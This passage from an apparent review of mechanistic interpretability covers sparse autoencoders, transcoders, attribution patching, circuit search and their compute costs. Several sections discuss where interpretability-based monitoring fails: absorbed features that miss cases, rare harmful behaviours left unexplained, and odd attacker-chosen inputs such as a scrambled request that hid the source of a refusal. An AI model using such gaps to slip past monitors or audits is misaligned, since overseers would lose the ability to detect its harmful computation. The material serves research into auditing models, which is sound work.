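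Transcoders did much better than neurons at covering specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected the phrase, then looked at the text that activated each most strongly. The transcoder feature responded to the phrase itself in 75.6 per cent of cases, and the neuron in almost none. Yet the neurons had an average detection score of 0.988, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, so the detection scores alone would not have shown the gap.

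### How dictionary size sets the grain

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) or transcoder has a dictionary of features, whose size researchers choose before training. A larger dictionary reproduces the model more accurately, but its features tend to be narrower. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a code that writes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In a larger dictionary, it underwent what researchers call feature splitting and became three features: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

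Splitting makes it harder to find a single feature for a general concept. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature they found was active on only some. The features also became less general as the dictionary grew. A smaller dictionary might contain a broader "during" feature, but it would also capture less of the model's computation.

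A general feature can also fail to activate on cases that more specific features cover, which researchers call absorption. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities that is inactive for New York and Los Angeles because narrower features cover those cities.

The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose a model represents "city" and "Paris" as perpendicular directions of length one, and both are present whenever a text mentions Paris. A dictionary could switch on a feature for each at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2. Or its Paris feature could point halfway between the two directions, and its city feature could stay off for Paris. The sum of the two directions has length √2, so the Paris feature alone reproduces it exactly at a strength of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but absorption lowers the penalty. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves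 that this happens more generally when one concept never occurs without another. Someone who used the city feature as a monitor would miss every mention of Paris and could not detect the problem from the reconstruction error.

### No size gives basic units

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough dictionary might reveal a model's "true features". Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, argue that no dictionary size would do this. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its members are atomic, meaning they cannot be broken down further.

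Stitching tests whether a smaller SAE is complete by moving features into it from a larger one. If the smaller SAE lacks the information that a feature carries, adding the feature reduces the reconstruction error. If it already has the information, the combined SAE counts it twice and the error rises, so the new feature has to replace its counterpart. Trying every combination would take too long, so the method compares the features' directions. In GPT-2 small, adding a feature tended to help when its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

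By this comparison, 657 of the 1,536 features in one SAE had no close match in an SAE half its size. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest features in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE was also especially inaccurate on texts where that feature was active. So a small dictionary omits some concepts, as well as describing others more coarsely.

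Large dictionaries have the opposite problem, because some of their features are combinations. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one needs to be active at a time. The nine features contain no more information than the six, but the sparsity penalty favours them.

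To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the feature directions of another SAE. It had 2,304 features and used about four of them, on average, to describe each of 49,152 features from GPT-2 small. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. The meta-SAE's features closely resembled those of similarly sized SAEs trained directly on the model. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, picked the right feature from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

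The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the feature directions, so the breakdown is partial. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and did not include the largest SAEs. They don't know whether canonical units exist, and suggest that researchers either look for them by other means or try several dictionary sizes and keep the one that suits the task.

It also looks doubtful that training produces a unique set of features. When Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained transcoders from different random starting points, about 9,800 of the features in a dictionary of 32,000 had a close match in another run. In a dictionary of a million, only 22,000 did, or about 2 per cent. Many of the features that recurred corresponded to single neurons in the original model. This suggests that a larger dictionary adds many features that depend on the training run, although some unmatched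 features may still be interpretable and useful.

### How much is left over

The usual measure of what an SAE or transcoder misses is the share of variance it leaves unexplained. Anthropic's largest cross-layer transcoders left 11.5 per cent unexplained in an 18-layer research model and 21.7 per cent in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although the Haiku transcoder had three times as many features.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report newer figures for an open model in *Cross-Layer TopK*. They trained cross-layer transcoders on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base, and their best version left 27 per cent unexplained. It had 32,768 features in each of the model's 36 layers and kept the 360 strongest across all layers active on each token.

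That average hides large differences between layers. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer the same number of active features, the unexplained share was 5 to 12 per cent in the first few layers, more than 40 per cent in layers 15 to 19, and less than 4 per cent in the last. Letting layers share the 360 features reduced the unexplained share in those middle layers by less than two percentage points. In Claude, Lindsey and colleagues usually found the more abstract concepts in the middle of their graphs. If Qwen is similar, the transcoder is least accurate in the layers that represent these concepts.

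Doubling the dictionary reduced the unexplained share by about 11 per cent, for example from 27 to 24 per cent. If that trend continued, halving the share would take a dictionary about 76 times as large. But Zhuo and colleagues tested only a fourfold range of sizes, so the trend may not hold that far.

In an attribution graph, the unexplained part is the share of influence on the answer that comes from error terms. Zhuo and colleagues averaged the two standard scores, replacement and completeness, over 100 prompts and got 0.617 and 0.902. The replacement score means that about 38 per cent of the influence on the answer started in an error term. The prompts came from the same kinds of text as the training data, and Zhuo and colleagues kept only those on which Qwen predicted the right token and the token was not too easy to guess. *CLT-Forge* reports a higher replacement score, about 0.8, but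 for much smaller models.

A transcoder with less reconstruction error does not always give a better graph. One version left 32 per cent of the variance unexplained and had a replacement score of 0.589, while another left 28 per cent unexplained but had a lower score of 0.577. The less accurate version had more active features per token (452 compared with 360), which gave its graphs more paths that avoided the error terms.

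Researchers then leave out more of the computation to make a graph readable. Ameisen and colleagues pruned a graph for one acronym to four different sizes, counting everything they removed as error:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The default setting keeps 55 nodes. A reader would have to study more than four times as many to raise completeness from 0.70 to 0.87.

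None of these scores measures whether a person learns anything from the graph. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of their prompts, and said that even their successful accounts capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Part of the reason is that many features in a graph do something obvious. In a graph for an addition problem, many features represent that the prompt is about maths, or make the model more likely to write some number. A graph could include all of these features and score well without explaining why the model chose the number it did.

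The scores also ignore inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default. When a question is about someone famous, such as Michael Jordan, other features suppress them. A standard graph shows only active features, so it omits this suppression, and the omission doesn't lower its scores. Researchers found the suppressed features by comparing the Michael Jordan prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

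### Dark matter

The unexplained remainder would be less troubling if it were random noise, or if larger dictionaries steadily removed it. Researchers at OpenAI found signs in 2024 that the error of SAEs levels off above zero as dictionaries grow. Engels, Smith and Tegmark therefore studied the errors themselves in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), using ready-made SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and two of Google's Gemma 2 models.

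Engels and colleagues first tried to predict each SAE's errors from the activations it was reconstructing. A linear map predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the SAE. For most SAEs, an even simpler linear function predicted 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in the errors' size. Noise unrelated to the activations could not be predicted this way. They think that SAEs are largely failing to learn some whole subspaces.

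Engels and colleagues then looked at the part of the error that a linear map cannot predict. Suppose an SAE leaves 20 per cent of the variance unexplained, and a linear map can predict 60 per cent of that error. The predictable part is then 12 percentage points and the unpredictable part is 8. If a larger dictionary reduces the total to 14 points but the unpredictable part stays at 8, all the improvement has come from the predictable part. In the middle layers they studied, the unpredictable part did stay roughly constant as dictionaries grew, with the number of active features held fixed. In some other layers it shrank a little.

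Larger SAEs also performed poorly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. A researcher could therefore use a small SAE to predict where a large one will fail, but increasing the size may not fix those failures.

The unpredictable part of the error does not seem to be mostly ordinary features that SAEs have yet to learn. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on it, 59 per cent remained unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for an SAE trained on the predictable part, and the features were somewhat harder to interpret. The model does use the unpredictable part, since adding it back to the SAE's reconstruction restored the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. A more powerful way of choosing which features to activate reduced the total error by 3 to 5 per cent but barely changed the unpredictable part.

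This is good evidence against relying on larger SAEs alone, at least for the middle layers of these models. Keeping more features active did reduce the unpredictable part, but it also gives people more to read. It is less clear whether cross-layer transcoders have a similar limit. The curve Zhuo and colleagues fitted has no floor, but a fourfold range of sizes is too small to reveal one reliably.

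### Explaining fewer inputs more accurately

People who test high-level algorithms face a similar choice when an algorithm only partly fits the network. Pîslar and colleagues make the choice explicit by letting different algorithms explain different inputs.

Strength here means the share of inputs that an explanation covers. An input counts as covered only if its assigned algorithm has real intermediate steps, such as "add a and b first, then add c". The other inputs go to a trivial algorithm that computes the whole answer in one step and so always passes the test.

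The researcher sets the interchange intervention accuracy that each algorithm must reach on the inputs assigned to it, and a search then looks for as many suitable inputs as possible. For a small example, take ten inputs and suppose that the two swaps between any pair either both work or both fail. Swaps work between all of inputs 1 to 6. Input 7 works with four of those six, input 8 with four of the first seven, input 9 with two of the first eight, and input 10 with two of the first nine. If we add the inputs one at a time, coverage rises and accuracy falls:

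| Inputs explained | Pairs that work | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15 of 15 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 19 of 21 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 23 of 28 | 0.82 |
| 90% | 25 of 36 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 27 of 45 | 0.60 |

If we demand perfect accuracy, this algorithm explains six inputs. Suppose a second algorithm works for every swap among inputs 7, 8 and 9. Together, the two explain nine of the ten inputs, and only input 10 is left to the trivial algorithm.

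Combining algorithms helped in a similar way on real networks. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to evaluate short logical formulas, which had 64 possible inputs. When perfect accuracy was required, single algorithms explained at most about half the inputs, while one combination explained 75 per cent and another 88 per cent. When the required accuracy was only 0.8, every algorithm, alone or combined, covered all the inputs, so their coverage could not be usefully compared at that threshold.

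The method's weakness is that the search chooses inputs by whether their swaps work, so the resulting groups may not follow any rule a person could state. Without such a rule, nobody can tell in advance which algorithm should apply to a new input. One way to look for a rule is to train classifiers to describe the groups, as Li and colleagues did for similar groups.

### Turning explanations into proofs

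In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measure the trade-off by using an explanation to prove a claim about a model's performance. A good explanation should allow a short proof of a strong claim. If the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to be longer or the claim weaker.

They trained 151 tiny transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model had one attention head and no MLP layers. The head copies what it attends to, and it attends more to larger numbers. Its attention grows about 3.4-fold each time a number increases by one. Each proof is a calculation that guarantees a minimum accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Wherever the explanation doesn't specify what part of the model does, the proof assumes the worst case, like an ablation that replaces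 the unexplained parts with the most damaging values.

| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation: run every input | about 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| The model's separate paths | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| The paths and what the head does | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The 34-million-operation proof is shorter because it needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues prove that if the model is right on all such sequences built in a certain way from an input's numbers, it is also right on that input. This step makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it can guarantee by less than five percentage points. The shortest proof in the table is only another 16 times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points. The models are right 99.9 per cent of the time, so the lost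 points come from what the explanation does not account for.

Small unexplained parts of a model can make a proof about it too weak to be useful. The head's preference for larger numbers accounts for almost all of the matrix that sets its attention, and the next component is about 600 times smaller. But that matrix is a product of several others. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of those separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They had no short explanation of why the errors stay small in practice, and they suspect that larger networks have the same problem.

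The method can also be used to grade explanations. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter for models that matched the simplified account more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs for judging any causal explanation of a network, because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. But the results so far, from these tiny transformers, don't show that anyone could write a useful proof for a language model. Gross and colleagues also learned nothing qualitatively new about how their models work.

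### Rare behaviours and narrow questions

Safety researchers often care most about a model's rare behaviours, and average coverage is a poor guide to whether an explanation accounts for them. Suppose a model helps with an attack in one conversation out of 100,000, and an explanation accounts for 99 per cent of all conversations. Out of 10 million conversations, 100,000 would be unexplained, and these could include all 100 of the harmful ones. Raising coverage to 99.9 per cent would leave 10,000 unexplained, which could still include all 100.

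Rare cases are also more likely to be left unexplained. As Engels and colleagues note, earlier work found that whether an SAE learns a concept depends predictably on how often the concept occurs. A dictionary may have no feature for a concept that appears on one token in a million. Even if the dictionary reconstructed nothing on those tokens, the average error would typically rise by only about one part in a million.

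Unusual wording causes similar trouble. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, in scrambled spelling and capitals, for a program to search for passwords. Claude refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. People who attack models choose odd inputs on purpose, and a score measured on ordinary text will overstate how well a method works on those inputs. Lindsey and colleagues accept that their method would very probably miss important safety-relevant computation. If it found nothing wrong with a model, they would count that as only weak evidence that the model was safe.

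One reply is that nobody needs to explain a whole model to answer a narrow question. For the rigged calculator, for example, a graph of a single answer was enough. Lindsey and colleagues add that researchers may be able to test a hypothesis with a simple tool such as a linear probe, but they expect that coming up with the hypothesis will often be harder.

This reply is convincing as an answer to why a model did something on a particular occasion, but much less so as an answer to whether a model will ever do something, because that depends on inputs nobody has examined. An auditor can make the second question more manageable by limiting it to a stated class of inputs, such as disguised requests for malware. The auditor would then have to measure coverage on those inputs, since a good average on ordinary text is weak evidence of good coverage on them.

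## What each abstraction costs on the largest models

Measuring coverage and testing an explanation both require running a method many times, and the most important models are large. The work consists of computing the effects of interventions, training a second model, labelling units, and reading the result. Better hardware and estimation methods reduce the effort for the first two. The last two depend on judgement and take more effort as the number of units grows.

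### One run for every unit

Patching every unit separately takes one run of the model per unit per prompt. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and 14,336 neurons. Each head or neuron counts as a separate unit at each token position.

| Units | Number per position | Runs for a 20-token prompt | Runs for 100 such prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 1,024 | 20,480 | about 2 million |
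| Neurons | 458,752 | about 9.2 million | about 920 million |

The number of patching runs grows with both the model and the prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron positions for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. At 100 runs a second, patching them all for a single pair of prompts would take about ten months.

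Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate from the gradient:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

Here a is the unit's activation on the original prompt, a′ is its activation on the other prompt, and m is the measure of behaviour. Two forward passes supply the activations, and one backward pass supplies the gradient for every unit at once. The 100 prompts above therefore need 200 forward passes and 100 backward passes, whether the units are heads or neurons. The same saving in compute applies to learned features, as *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* points out.

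Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking the units by these estimates and then patching the top ones exactly. This exposes units that the gradient ranks too high, but misses important units that it ranks too low to be checked.

### How accurate the estimates are

A gradient gives the slope at one point, so it can misestimate the effect of a patch that makes a large change. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and the difference between their attention scores is 6. The head gives the first token a weight of 0.998, where the slope is only 0.0025. If a patch lowers the difference to −2, the weight falls to 0.12, a change of −0.88. The gradient predicts a change of −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02, which is about 45 times too small.

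Cancellation can also hide a unit's effect. If a unit's direct effect on the answer is 5 and its indirect effect through later layers is −4, its true effect is 1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by a quarter makes the estimated total zero. Kramár and colleagues reduce the attention problem by recomputing the exact attention weights and then applying the gradient, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes. For cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time. They also patch random groups of the remaining units to put a statistical limit on the size of any effect they missed.

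*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the plain estimates with exact patching on the connections between components. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27) and the estimates were typically about twice the true size, but they were still useful for finding circuits. According to *RelP* (2025), the RelP rule that Arora and colleagues used for neurons matches exact patching more closely, especially for the residual stream and MLP outputs.

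Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. Over 14 combinations of model and task, it ran from 7 to 69 per cent. They trace most of it to the way later layers respond to a patch, and correct for this by adding a term for curvature:

corrected effect = (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a + ½ (a′ − a)ᵀ H (a′ − a)

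H is the matrix of second derivatives of m. If m = a² and a patch moves a from 1 to 3, the true change in m is 8. The gradient term gives 4, and the curvature term adds the missing 4. For less regular functions, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into several smaller steps and correct each one.

| Model and task | Plain estimate | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Mary and John sentences | 18% | 12% | 3% |
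| Pythia 410M, Mary and John sentences | 22% | 47% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Mary and John sentences | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53% | 51% | 49% |

The correction works well for some tasks but hardly at all for factual recall in Llama, where over 90% of the error remains even after five steps. Errors of this size can change which units are included in a circuit. One GPT-2 head known to detect repeated names has the seventh-largest true effect, but the plain estimate ranks it 27th. The correction does at least take a manageable amount of compute. On the models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, the one-step version took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours per task, while Zhang and Wang put integrated gradients, applied to each head separately, at about 25 GPU-days.

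Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found a remedy for single neurons that takes less compute. On a given prompt, many of the gradient's errors have the same sign, so the researchers patch a small, varied sample of neurons exactly and add the median error to the estimates they have not checked. If the sampled estimates are typically 0.02 too low, they add 0.02 to every unchecked estimate. They use the rest of their 256 exact measurements per layer on the neurons with the largest estimates.

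The procedure lowered the average error by 11 to 26 per cent compared with spending the same time on exact measurements alone. The remaining error was about 1 per cent of the total effect, although that figure isn't comparable with Zhang and Wang's, which covers only the most important components. On Qwen3-32B, the procedure took 3.5 to 6.5 seconds per layer. If all 64 layers took as long as the three tested, one prompt would take four to seven minutes. Reusing corrections from earlier prompts was riskier. It cut the error in average effects by at least 75 per cent on factual recall but raised it by 52 per cent for one model on the Mary and John sentences.

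### Coarser units and the Chinchilla test

Researchers who don't trust gradient estimates can reduce compute by testing larger units instead. *Failure by Interference* (2025), which studies why models make mistakes with balanced brackets, tried gradient approximations and got circuits with poor faithfulness. It then used exact patching, but to limit compute it searched only among attention heads and left every MLP layer in the circuit, so the search couldn't show which MLP layers mattered.

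Tom Lieberum and other DeepMind researchers also analyzed whole heads and MLP layers instead of individual neurons in 2023, when they tested whether circuit analysis would scale to Chinchilla. The model has about 5,200 of these components, compared with 2.6 million neurons. They studied how the model turns a known answer to a multiple-choice question into the right letter. Patching worked much as it did on small models and pointed to a small set of heads and MLP layers.

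Explaining those heads was harder. The ones that picked the correct letter seemed to represent its position in a list, such as "second item", but this only partly explained their behavior when the researchers replaced the usual letters with random labels. This suggests that scaling the computation to 70 billion parameters was easier than scaling the interpretation.

### Searching for the smallest circuit

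Testing units one at a time does not show which set of them works best together. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads alone have 2¹⁴⁴ possible subsets, or about 2 × 10⁴³.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that it is NP-hard to find a circuit below a given size that reproduces a network's output, even for a single input. An algorithm that is efficient in every case is therefore unlikely to exist. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or a circuit close to the smallest size is acceptable. The proofs concern multilayer perceptrons, which transformers contain, and they describe the worst case. Trained networks could have a structure that makes the search easier, but Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this.

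They also identify a weaker goal that is easy to reach, which is finding a quasi-minimal circuit. Such a circuit reproduces the output and contains at least one unit whose removal breaks the circuit, but its other units may be unnecessary. Common search methods, which remove components one at a time when doing so changes little, are well suited to finding such circuits. That would explain why published circuits often contain parts they don't need.

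*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example of how such a search gets stuck. Suppose a network should output its second input, x₂. One unit outputs x₂, two others output x₁, and the network combines all three with "exclusive or", so the two copies of x₁ cancel out. Removing either copy alone breaks the circuit, so a search that removes one unit at a time keeps both, even though removing both would leave a one-unit circuit that still outputs x₂.

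Stronger guarantees need more tests. Llama 3.1 8B has 459,000 neurons, ignoring positions. Finding a quasi-minimal circuit by binary search takes roughly 19 tests, while one pass through all the neurons takes 459,000. Repeating the pass until no single neuron can be removed could take about 210 billion tests.

Hadad and colleagues also replaced each test on sampled inputs with a proof covering a whole region of inputs. On a small image classifier, this increased the search time from under a second to about 50 minutes. The proofs were still useful, because the circuits found by sampling held throughout the region in only 10 to 47 per cent of cases across four datasets. But the circuits in these networks had at most dozens of filters or neurons, and verification tools cannot yet handle frontier language models.

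### Training a dictionary

Neurons are already part of the model, but learned features require training before anyone can study them. In the Gemma Scope suite of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, the amount of training data grows with the number of features. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) lists the amounts for one layer of the 2-billion-parameter model. Autoencoders with about 16,000 features used 4 billion tokens, those with 32,000 to 524,000 used 8 billion, and those with a million used 16 billion.

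At that layer, each token produces a vector of 2,304 numbers. Storing them at two bytes each takes about 18 terabytes for 4 billion tokens and 74 terabytes for 16 billion. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers normally train a separate autoencoder for each layer. Storing the residual stream at all 26 layers for 4 billion tokens would take about 480 terabytes. Computing activations during training avoids the storage but requires running the model again for each new training run.

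A million-feature dictionary for this layer has about 4.8 billion weights in its encoder and decoder, nearly twice as many as the whole model. It has 64 times as many features as the smallest dictionary and is trained on four times as much data, so training it with a straightforward implementation takes about 256 times as much computation. In 2024, OpenAI trained a 16-million-feature autoencoder on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens.

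Features that write to several layers need even more weights. The cross-layer transcoder that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B has 32,768 features in each of 36 layers. If every feature has a separate 4,096-number output vector for its own layer and each later one, the decoder alone has about 89 billion weights, eleven times as many as the model. Even per-layer transcoders have spread more slowly than autoencoders. *Gemma Scope* (2024) describes one suite of them, for the 2-billion-parameter model only.

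Models that describe activations in words need less data than dictionaries do. Barez reports in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* that Transluce's concept decoder used about 100 million tokens, a small fraction of what the dictionaries above used. But the describing model is a language model, often a copy of the target, and a natural language autoencoder needs two copies. For a frontier model, fine-tuning and running those copies may take more compute than a dictionary for one layer would.

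### Thousands of tokens at a time

Most circuit methods explain one token. An agent may write thousands while it plans, calls tools and reads the results, and its important decision may not occur at any single token. If an agent writes 10,000 tokens and each gets its own attribution graph, pruned to the default 55 nodes, the reader would have 550,000 nodes to examine. Natural language autoencoders have a similar problem. At about 500 tokens per description, describing every activation at one layer for the same 10,000 tokens would take 5 million tokens of text.

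Each calculation also takes more compute when the text is long. A naive implementation of the exact attention correction that Kramár and colleagues use would need compute that grows with the cube of the text's length. The compute for their faster version grows with the square, so a text ten times as long takes 100 times as much instead of 1,000.

A researcher can use fewer passes by explaining a whole passage at once. The passage's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and one backward pass can give the gradient of that sum. But the result mixes the reasons for every word in the passage, including grammar and spelling. It also holds the text fixed, whereas a real change inside an agent could alter its next sentence and everything after it.

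Resampling, as in the thought-anchors method, deals with that problem by letting the model continue writing. With 100 continuations from just before each sentence and 100 from just after it, averaging 2,000 tokens each, a response of 150 sentences would take 60 million tokens. Even then, only large effects can be detected reliably. Estimating a sentence's effect to within 5 percentage points, at 95 per cent confidence, can take nearly 800 continuations from each point.

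Turn-averaged autoencoders require less work because they describe a whole turn of a conversation with one set of features. Like resampling, they make long transcripts manageable by using a coarser unit. Neither method shows how the network computed a particular step, so a researcher who needs the mechanism still has to choose a few tokens and trace them.

### Handing the work to AI agents

Nobody can label 16 million features by hand. If a language model reads 2,000 tokens of examples for each feature, labelling them all takes 32 billion tokens, which is expensive but possible. In 2023, researchers had GPT-4 write explanations for neurons in GPT-2. AI agents now design experiments too, as they did for the neurons Tigges and colleagues studied, and systems such as InterpAgent revise their hypotheses after testing them.

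The measured error rates vary widely with the task. On a fairly easy test, a judge model using Tigges and colleagues' descriptions was wrong only 5 per cent of the time about whether a neuron would fire. But Claude Opus 4.7 barely beat random ranking when it used activating texts to predict which feature would change an answer. Lek and colleagues found no support in the source text for most of the claims they checked in natural language descriptions.

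Agents therefore seem much better at identifying when a unit is active than what it does. This matters because a wrong label is as fluent as a right one.

Checking the average quality of labels takes fairly little work. A random sample of 738 labels gives the error rate to within 5 percentage points, however many labels there are, by the formula Asiaee uses for interventions. Checking the sample at five minutes per label takes about 60 hours. But if 10 per cent of the sampled labels are wrong, a dictionary of 16 million features has about 1.6 million wrong labels, and the sample doesn't show which ones. An auditor who relies on a particular feature still has to test it.

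Agents that generate hypotheses create a similar problem. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 ideas about a model, of which 50 are true. If its tests confirm 80 per cent of the true ideas and 5 per cent of the false ones, it will report 40 real findings and about 48 false ones. Running more agents produces more of both. Researchers' work shifts from finding explanations to deciding which to believe, and cheaper agents do not reduce that work unless their tests also become stricter.

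Barez proposes judging automated explanations by whether they help an expert catch a model's mistakes. In his main example, a doctor questions a model's diagnosis, and an agent reports which assumption the model relied on. The doctor recognises that the assumption is wrong for this patient, and the agent chooses how to edit the model and checks for side effects. An explanation that persuades the doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis counts as a failure. This standard is more useful than how plausible a label sounds, but the proposal has no results yet. The approach also depends on scarce experts, and every permanent edit adds something else to check.

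### The five kinds of unit compared

Access limits these methods as much as computing power does. Outside researchers can resample a commercial model's text if its developer lets them continue a partial response, but every kind of unit in the table requires access to the model's internals. The time available also depends on the purpose, since an investigator can take days to study one incident, while a production monitor has to keep up with every conversation. The models listed are among the largest on which researchers have reported results, but their inclusion does not mean that the methods cover them well.

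| Unit | Main costs | Large models reached | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level algorithms | Thinking of the algorithm; training an alignment for each variable and location (Wu and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B (Sutter, Yao and colleagues) | Activations, and gradients through the frozen model (Geiger and colleagues) |
| Neurons | No training; labelling, then following up to hundreds of thousands per token (inneratom-ai) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in detail (Tigges and colleagues); preliminary audits of models with trillions of parameters (Cammarata) | Weights and activations (Shone and Dunlap) |
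| Learned features | Billions of training tokens per layer (*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*); labelling and grouping by hand (Ameisen and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size undisclosed (Lindsey and colleagues) | Activations for training; gradients for graphs (Ameisen and colleagues) |
| Parts of the weights | Extensive tuning for each model (Bushnaq and colleagues), or 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation for sparse training (Gao and colleagues) | 67 million parameters in a research paper (Bushnaq and colleagues); 13 billion in a blog post (bigsnarfdude) | All the weights (Bushnaq and colleagues), or control of training (Gao and colleagues) |
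| Descriptions in words | Fine-tuning two copies of the model; about 500 tokens per description; checking for invented details (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6, size undisclosed (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | Activations, and a copy of the model to fine-tune (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) |
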